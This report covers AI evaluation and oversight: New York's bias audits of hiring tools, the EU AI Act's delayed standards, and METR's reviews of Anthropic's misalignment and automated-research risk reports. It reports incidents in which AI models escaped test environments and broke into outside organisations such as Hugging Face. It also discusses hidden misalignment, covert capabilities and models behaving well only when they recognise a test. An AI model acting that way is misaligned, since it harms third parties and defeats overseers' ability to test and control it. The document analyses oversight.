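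The department has a new commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale. The alert advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. However, most of the department initiatives it lists concern prices, subscriptions and customer service, so the extra staff may not spend much time on hiring audits.

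### Which problems a better formula would solve

Changing the formula would not have led employers to conduct audits if they had decided the law didn't cover them. To get those audits, the city would have to widen the definition, require every employer that uses such a tool to register it, or investigate without waiting for complaints. Even with perfect enforcement, a tool that selected at random could still score near 1, and the audits would not cover applicants' age.

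The problems with pooled and invented data arise instead because the city standardised the final division but left employers and auditors much freedom over which numbers to use in it. A stricter standard could require employers to publish their own results alongside the pooled ones, and to calculate ratios at the cut-off they actually use. The second requirement would combine a common formula with a cut-off fitted to each employer.

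Many of Gerchick and colleagues' recommendations would also standardise more of the process. The researchers want a central public collection of audits, a common file format and clear rules for handling missing data. They spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the audits, partly because employers posted them in different places and sometimes replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

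### The case for one simple figure

The impact ratio is easy to calculate, since an auditor needs only the number of applicants and the number selected in each group. A small employer that couldn't afford to interview staff and observe recruiters could probably manage it. Employers must publish the counts as well as the ratios, so readers can check the division and work out the margin of error, which the rule doesn't require.

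Published figures in a common form also let researchers look for patterns across companies. Gerchick and colleagues combined 116 audits from 11 auditors into one dataset. All the results below 0.8 came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. Employers might not have made the comparisons involving race if the law hadn't required them.

The figures are less comparable than they look, though, because even a one-line formula needs detailed instructions if auditors are to apply it consistently. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 by definition, yet 54% of audits contained at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

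The rule's required calculations are a minimum, so auditors may also examine age or disability. Almost none of the published audits went beyond the required groups, so the city should not expect employers to volunteer analyses that could embarrass them.

Some employers responded to the law by no longer using the tools, even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). This might help applicants if the tools were biased. But no law requires employers to publish the same ratios for human recruiters, so applicants cannot tell whether the recruiters are fairer than the tools.

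### When compliance data become evidence of quality

Some companies have claimed much more than an impact ratio can support. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor's claim that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

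*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mistake in automated driving. California required companies testing automated cars to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stopped driving. People have used these reports to rank companies by safety, although the companies tested on different roads and under different conditions. Federal crash reports don't include the distance driven, so a company with 20 crashes in 10 million miles can look worse than one with five crashes in a million, even though its crash rate is lower.

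New York's audits avoid that error because employers must publish the number of applicants as well as the number selected. They share two other problems that Lin and colleagues identify. Similar selection rates are only one part of what people mean by a fair hiring tool, and pooled data may not reflect conditions at the employer that publishes them.

Better evidence usually requires data that only the company has. Lin and colleagues point to a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with estimates for human drivers. Waymo's involvement gave the researchers the mileage they needed, but the company had an interest in the result. Auditors of hiring tools face a similar difficulty because vendors hold much of the data and usually control access to the model.

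## The EU AI Act: general duties and the standards meant to fill them in

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, covers far more systems than New York's audit law, but its requirements are general, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The European standards bodies meant to supply the details are well behind schedule, and partly for that reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026.

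The Act bans a few uses of AI and puts heavy duties on those it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists high-risk examples including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots.

### High-risk systems

Providers must test a high-risk system before they put it on the market. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires them first to define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose, and then to test the system against them.

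Suppose a company sells a tool that sorts CVs. It chooses to measure the share of qualified applicants the tool wrongly rejects, and wants to be 95% confident that this share is below 10%. In a test with 200 qualified applicants, it can accept at most 12 wrongful rejections. A rival company sets its limit at 20%, which allows 30. A tool that wrongly rejects 25 of the 200 would fail the first company's test and pass the second's. Article 9 gives no figure, although a regulator could object that 20% is not appropriate for hiring.

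The company must choose its threshold before testing, so it cannot lower the threshold after a bad result. Article 9 doesn't require the company to publish the threshold, but the European Commission's *Article 15* requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it. A buyer can therefore at least find out what the company measured.

Testing is part of a wider duty to manage risk throughout the system's life. Providers must consider foreseeable misuse, the knowledge and training they can expect users to have, and data collected after launch. A provider that ran the same test for three years while its users changed would probably breach this duty. Much of this resembles context-driven testing, except that the law sets some of the aims. Providers must look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights even if no customer asks about them.

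### General-purpose models

Stricter rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning their abilities or reach could cause large-scale harm. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to carry out adversarial testing, or red teaming.

The law probably leans towards context-specific evaluation for high-risk systems and common protocols for general-purpose models because the latter have no single intended purpose. A provider cannot set one acceptable error rate for hiring, diagnosis and holiday planning. Some of the most serious risks, such as help with a cyberattack, also depend less on which company deploys the model.

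Regulators also need to compare these models with one another. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can qualify as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law treats the computing power used in training as a sign of such capabilities, but checking them directly would require giving several models the same tasks.

A common protocol can understate a model's dangerous abilities if evaluators apply it too rigidly, as the gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests. Article 55 allows some flexibility, since state-of-the-art protocols can include adapting the setup to each model.

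### What the Code of Practice leaves open

No harmonised standard exists yet for evaluating general-purpose models. Providers can instead follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which the European Commission has endorsed. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks.

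The code asks for evaluations that are at least state of the art and suit both the model and the risk. It lists methods such as question sets, red teaming and studies of how much a model helps people with a task, but only as examples. Evaluators must draw out the model's abilities well enough to avoid underestimating them, and their results should be repeatable and hold outside the test environment. They must also do some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.

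Signatories normally also have to bring in independent outside evaluators. There are exceptions, for instance if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the provider cannot find anyone qualified.

The code therefore standardises the main risks to assess, the quality of the work and, to some extent, who does it. It leaves the test questions, the setup and the acceptable level of risk largely to providers. Two companies could both follow the code and still produce results that nobody can compare, so the "standardised protocols" of Article 55 don't really exist yet.

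### How a harmonised standard works

Since 1985, EU product laws have set essential requirements and left the technical details to standards, according to the European Ombudsman. For the AI Act, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards. Once they publish one, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, at which point it becomes a harmonised standard.

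The Future of Life Institute's *Article 40* sets out a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities must presume that a provider following a harmonised standard complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers may ignore the standard, but they must then show compliance another way. Bolton warned that voluntary standards tend to become binding once regulators cite them, and the EU has deliberately built a mild form of this into its law.

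The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. The first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It applies to every sector, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". The standard covers quality management, including how a provider documents and controls its work. A provider could therefore follow it carefully and still sell an inaccurate CV tool, and the presumption would not help in a dispute about accuracy.

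### Late standards and new deadlines

The standards were due by 30 April 2025, according to Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, a paper on the Act's robustness duty. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 more than 14 months after that date, and the standards that bear most directly on testing are further behind:

| Duty | Standard | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Harmonised standard since October 2026 |
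| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Draft sent to national members in May 2026 |
| Robustness (Article 15) | EN 18229-5 | Project started in August 2026 |

The risk management draft is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a German project page, lists May 2025 as the start date for the project on accuracy and robustness. The committee had planned to cover these topics in part 2 of the same series, but by July 2026 part 2 dealt with transparency, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg.

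AI is also hard to standardise. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that AI systems behave partly at random and depend on their data, and that methods for evaluating them are immature.

The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for high-risk AI built into products such as lifts and toys will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that late standards and slow preparations by national governments had made the Act more of a burden than expected.

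The robustness standard could still miss the new date. There are only 16 months between the start of the project and December 2027, and EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to publication in the Official Journal. If publication takes as long for the robustness standard, the committee has about 13 months to write it, consult on it and get it approved. The new deadlines are fixed, so providers would have to meet the robustness duty even without a standard.

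### What "robust" leaves undecided

Without that standard, providers have little guidance. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and systems that are "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. It sets no metric or threshold, but requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

Tamponi and colleagues start from the common idea that a system is robust if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. To test this, evaluators must first decide which changes to try, which aspect of performance must stay stable and how much it may vary.

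The right aspect of performance depends on which errors matter. A video filter for children should let through almost nothing harmful, even if it blocks some harmless videos. A shop may accept false alarms from a theft-detection system if it catches most shoplifters. If poor lighting caused more false alarms but no more missed shoplifters, the shop might reasonably call the system robust, even though its overall accuracy had fallen.

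Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images to show how much the choice of changes can vary. One study looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides and tried six kinds of attack, making small deliberate alterations to the images to mislead the model. The other trained a model to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital, then tested it on American X-rays too. Both teams measured how far the AUC fell, but their tests had little else in common.

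This comparison shows only that the two teams chose different tests. A standard for medical imaging might reasonably require both kinds of test, because tissue slides also vary between hospitals and someone could tamper with an X-ray.

Tamponi and colleagues' argument against a single threshold is stronger. They want less tolerance where errors do more harm. If a standard let any system's detection rate fall by five percentage points in difficult conditions, a cancer detector could go from 98% to 93% and miss 70 cancers in every 1,000 instead of 20. A shop's system for detecting shoplifters would also miss another 50 in every 1,000, but the owner might hardly notice. A limit of half a point might suit the hospital but make the shop's system needlessly expensive. Even within medicine, a single threshold may not work, as Epic's sepsis alerts showed.

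### A repository of methods

Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping general standards for shared terms and principles, and adding more detailed standards for each field. A standard for medical imaging, for example, could list the changes a system is likely to encounter, their causes and ways to reduce their effects.

The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository to point providers to suitable benchmarks. It would link each risk to recommended tests, metrics and thresholds, along with their limitations. Providers could propose new methods and describe what had worked for them, and the standards bodies could use this to decide what to update. This would help because a written standard can go out of date long before a committee revises it.

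One weakness of the repository is that providers' contributions would be for information only, so a company that used a newly proposed method would not get the presumption of conformity until a harmonised standard included it. Companies would also have little reason to share a test that made their own product look bad. In New York, almost no published audit covered groups beyond those the law required, and there is no obvious reason to expect more openness here.

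The Commission's position is fairly close to that of its critics. Its Joint Research Centre wants a small number of general requirements that are still "sufficiently prescriptive and clear", a combination that Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible. But the Commission's formal request to the standards bodies also allows field-specific rules, and asks for at least a range of technical options with guidance on choosing between them. The 2025 plan for the accuracy and robustness standard, on DIN's earlier project page, included a method for adapting general requirements to particular fields. If the committee keeps that method in part 5, the standard will address some of the criticism.

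### Who benefits from vague duties

Fitting each threshold to its context also makes the law harder to enforce. If the Act set a maximum rate of wrongful rejections for hiring tools, a regulator could run a test and compare the result with the limit. When the Act requires an "appropriate" level instead, the regulator first has to establish what is appropriate, and may have to argue the point with a company that knows its product much better.

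Large companies can afford this kind of dispute more easily. Suppose a legal and technical opinion on what counts as "appropriate" costs €50,000. That is €50 per customer for a provider with 1,000 customers and €2,500 per customer for one with 20. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* lists a level playing field, particularly for small and medium-sized companies, as one aim of the standards. The legislators' explanation for the postponement suggests that general duties without standards cost companies a lot.

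Tamponi and colleagues would accept much of this, since they also complain that the Act leaves too much for providers to interpret. They propose detailed rules for each field, which could give a small company a definite list of tests without applying a hospital's limits to a shop. This seems better than one number for everybody, but it would require many more standards from committees that are already late. More detail would not necessarily help a small company either, because standards are under copyright and it might need a consultant to follow a long one.

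A field's standard could set fixed minimum requirements for errors that everyone agrees are serious, and leave providers to justify their other thresholds. Regulators could then deal with the worst products quickly and save the harder arguments for cases where context matters.

### Sandboxes and real-world testing

Article 9 lets providers test systems in real-world conditions but doesn't require them to. A company could therefore rely on laboratory tests and miss problems that arise only when people use the system, like those found in the medical trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues.

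The Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test systems in real or nearly real conditions under the supervision of a national authority. The authority supplies resources such as data and testing infrastructure. A small company could use a sandbox to find out what threshold its regulator considers appropriate before it pays for a full evaluation.

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one general sandbox can serve every sector and want specialised ones for high-risk systems. An exam-scoring tool and a surgical robot need different data, equipment and supervisors. They would also include sandboxes in the repository so other companies could learn from the tests.

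The AI Omnibus widened access to sandboxes and added one at EU level, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. National governments have until 2 August 2027 to set up their own, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. If a country waits until then, a company with a stand-alone high-risk system would have only four months to use the sandbox before the main rules apply.

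### The Commission's powers

The rules for general-purpose models are further along. Providers have had to follow them since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can fine a company for refusing a request for information, and that its powers apply wherever the company is headquartered.

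The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team of that size could not design a separate evaluation for every important use of every model, so it will have to rely heavily on providers' own results. Those results would be much easier to check if providers used common protocols.

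National authorities will do much of the enforcement for high-risk systems, and many have been slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

### Whether the Act covers research testing

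The Commission's first major cases may concern accidents during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests.

According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily, but its AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's first round of requests, to providers of the most advanced models, covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

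Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Containment during testing seems well suited to a common standard. Evaluators may need different questions and tools for different models, but hardly any legitimate test requires a model to break into another organisation's computers. The International Network already advises evaluators to isolate the test environment, though its guide is voluntary.

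The companies may be able to argue that the Act doesn't apply. It excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (quoted in IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*), so some lawyers think it doesn't cover the incidents. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

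Much may depend on whether the models were already on the market when the companies tested them. If they were, the exemption is harder to invoke, because it covers only the period before release. If they were not, the companies can argue that the models did not yet legally count as general-purpose models, so Article 55 did not apply. The Commission could reply that this reading would give the word "development" little effect. The Commission's guidelines on the Act are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question authoritatively.

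## Independent reviews of frontier AI developers

A general-purpose model has no single deployment context for its developer to test, but the developer knows one context well, which is its own company. The company's staff often use a model before anyone else does, and an AI agent working there may write code that trains or monitors later models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that for most kinds of misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, use by customers is less likely to lead to a catastrophe than the company's own internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that one of Anthropic's safety frameworks has no binding rules on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

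### Testing abilities and reviewing safeguards

Dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, depend little on who deploys the model, so standardised tests suit them. Safeguards vary much more between companies, so an evaluator has to examine each company separately. A developer's chance of catching a misbehaving agent, for example, depends on what the agent may do without approval, how much of its work the company checks and who responds to alerts. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a similar division, in which developers typically assess a model's capabilities and then their own mitigations, and outside assessors can help with both.

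The second step is necessary even when a model scores well on a behaviour test. If a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 test runs, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful actions is below about 0.3%. But a company that gave the model a million tasks could see up to 3,000 harmful actions, even if the test resembled real work perfectly. Whether any of them did serious damage would depend on the safeguards.

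Common tests of ability can also become too easy. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, so METR could not use them to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR (2026) still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on the general trend in capabilities and on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic.

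### Anthropic's argument

On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review examined the August report's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026.

Anthropic supports this claim with eight smaller ones. It first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. It then considers known misalignment, hidden misalignment that appears only in some situations, and severe hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. It expects its safeguards to prevent a catastrophe in the first two cases, but calls this only "somewhat likely" in the third. The argument therefore relies heavily on severe, pervasive misalignment being very unlikely.

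Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking so: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes that staff deliberately made adversarial, how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. It says each reason alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The reasons are stronger together, but only to the extent that they can fail independently. If models behaved well whenever they recognised a test, both the alignment tests and the company's experience with earlier models could be misleading. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument.

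### Agreement for a different reason

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall risk. But Jurkovic and colleagues based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

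The reason for agreeing matters because the next model will probably be more capable. In this invented example, a company and a reviewer agree about the present model but not about its successor:

| | Company | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is misaligned | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that a misaligned model is capable of causing a catastrophe | 10% | 0.2% |
| Chance that safeguards fail to stop it | 10% | 50% |
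| Overall risk | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Overall risk if the chance in the second row rises to 50% | 0.05% | 2.5% |

The reviewer and the company give the same estimate of the present risk, but the reviewer's estimate for the next model is 50 times the company's. Someone who read only that the reviewer agreed with the company would miss this difference.

### What a test score could not have shown

Ability tests can support the judgement that a model is too weak to do much harm, but they cannot show whether a company's methods would detect a larger risk or whether its argument relies too much on one premise. Someone has to read the argument to assess those things. Another team of reviewers might have weighed it differently, and a single review cannot show how much their conclusions would vary.

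In an earlier review of a different section, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic had cited a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that appeared later, including its own evaluations of the model.

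One of the October findings also depended on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and readers of the public version cannot check that conclusion.

METR's access was also limited. It worked only from the internal version of the report and called its review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have removed any part of the review or stopped its publication, but it removed nothing. METR made only minor changes, which did not alter its conclusions. The published criticism is some evidence that Anthropic did not abuse its veto, but a reviewer who knows about a veto may still write more cautiously.

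### More access, less published evidence

Anthropic changed these terms in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR staff moved into the company's offices and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

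On 5 November METR published two further assessments based on extensive non-public data. One, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measured how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and reveal whether they depended on redacted material. The November verdict was therefore better informed than October's, but the public could check less of the evidence behind it.

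The other assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that the risk was low. But METR thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

| METR's review | What METR had | Catastrophic risk | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, automated research | The report and other non-public material | Very low | The report's evidence did not establish its conclusion |
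| 20 October 2026, misalignment | The internal report only | Low | The report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| 5 November 2026, automated research | The private report and extensive non-public data | Low | Models may have crossed the early warning threshold |

Setting a threshold in advance did not remove the need for judgement. Much of the redacted evidence about the speed of research had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

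### Standardising the reviewer

If reviewers need freedom to choose their questions, a standard could instead cover the conditions they work under. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of independent research groups, takes this approach in its AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency.

AVERI, a non-profit that former OpenAI policy chief Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has a more graduated scheme. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which he wrote with more than 30 researchers and governance experts, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 covers audits of limited duration, and level 4 requires continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends level 1 as the baseline for advanced AI generally. The Decoder describes level 1 as roughly current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted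 access, and level 4 as "treaty-grade". The levels are still a proposal, but readers could use them to tell how thorough a review was. At present, "METR reviewed it" can mean that METR read one report or that it spent weeks inside the company.

A common rule on access can also lead a developer to find problems before the reviewer has read anything. Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This is only one episode, but Anthropic might not have found the missing set if it hadn't had to prepare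 the records for an outsider.

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that an evaluator's access shapes the entire method. A reviewer who can only send prompts to a model will test the model, while one who can question staff and read logs can examine the safeguards. A standard that guaranteed only prompt access would in practice limit reviewers to testing the model, even if it formally let them choose their tests.

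*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), discusses why evaluators should state a test's aim and the context of use it represents. A standard for reviews of developers could also require reviewers to list what they asked to see and did not get. METR did something similar in November with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

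Giving reviewers access also creates security risks. In 2026 attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But a reviewer who can see what an employee of a leading developer sees is an attractive target, so a standard would need to cover the reviewer's security too.

### Licensing evaluators

A draft American law has raised the question of who should decide which evaluators are good enough. Anthropic circulated the draft in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers' models. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and the evaluator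 would have to report any imminent risk within 72 hours.

The draft has no licensing requirement, and evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, contrasts it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July that includes requirements for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. New York's bias audits make this plausible, since auditors there need no qualifications either.

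There is a reasonable case against strict licensing now. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of how AI systems might escape human control is still early, with no settled methods for measuring the risk. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. A licensing exam would have to test knowledge of methods that may soon look wrong. Critics of tester certification made a similar complaint, that it rewarded learning a syllabus. An exam could also exclude some of the few people able to do the work.

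But a licence could begin without prescribing methods. It could first cover conflicts of interest, security and the duty to report, which are easier to define, and add requirements for competence as the field develops. The draft would prevent this because it does not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators. Developers would have to follow the first version until Congress passed another law, and the draft would also override many state laws on AI. This rigidity seems a worse flaw than the lack of a licence at the start.

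An evaluator's warning would also carry little legal weight. To block a model, the department would have to make its own case to a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the evaluator. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to change the wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

### Slow, scarce and hard to compare

METR published its misalignment review 14 weeks after mid-July and its review of automated research more than two weeks after that. Both reviews covered the July models, and developers release new models every few months. An automated benchmark can score a model on the day it is ready. Placing reviewers inside the company should shorten the delay, because they can follow its work as it happens instead of waiting for a report, but it takes more people. Six METR staff now work at one developer, and several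 other developers need reviewers.

Hiring may be a bigger obstacle to independent reviews than money. Reviewers must understand advanced models well enough to question the companies that build them, and those companies hire the same people. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch and wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff.

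Reviews are difficult to compare because even METR's reviews of one company, Anthropic, have used different evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts and other material, and METR (2026) also received non-public evidence for its March review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6. For the October review, METR had only the internal report. If METR had become more worried between two of these reviews, readers could not easily have told whether the risk had grown or METR had seen more evidence.

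Reviewers can reduce this problem by examining several companies in the same way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) did this in a pilot study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering the same four-week period at each. Reviewers can also combine individual review with common tests. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that access matters, but so do repeatable tests and the evaluator's expertise.

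### Depending on the developer

The most serious objection to these reviews is that METR works at Anthropic only because Anthropic allows it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the independence rules for accountants.

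METR's record partly addresses this concern. It found a miscounted survey, called a report far from adequate, and said that a client's models might have crossed a warning threshold, none of which a timid reviewer would have published. However, it agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three 2026 reviews in the table. METR may well have been right, but nobody has yet seen what happens when it tells a developer that the risk is high and a profitable model should not be released.

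Some of the evaluators' dependence on developers is easier to remove. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and a law could require this. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have developers pay into a common fund for assessments, so that no evaluator relies on fees from the company it examines. Neither measure would stop a developer from withdrawing access after a bad review.

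Evaluators need a right of access that the developer cannot cancel. The EU's Code of Practice partly provides this by asking developers of models with systemic risk to give outside evaluators free access, as Fortune (2026) reports. But the code is voluntary and does not define "appropriate" access, and access to a model is much more limited than access to a company's logs and staff. The Commission can legally demand more, but its small team would probably need outside experts for much of the work.
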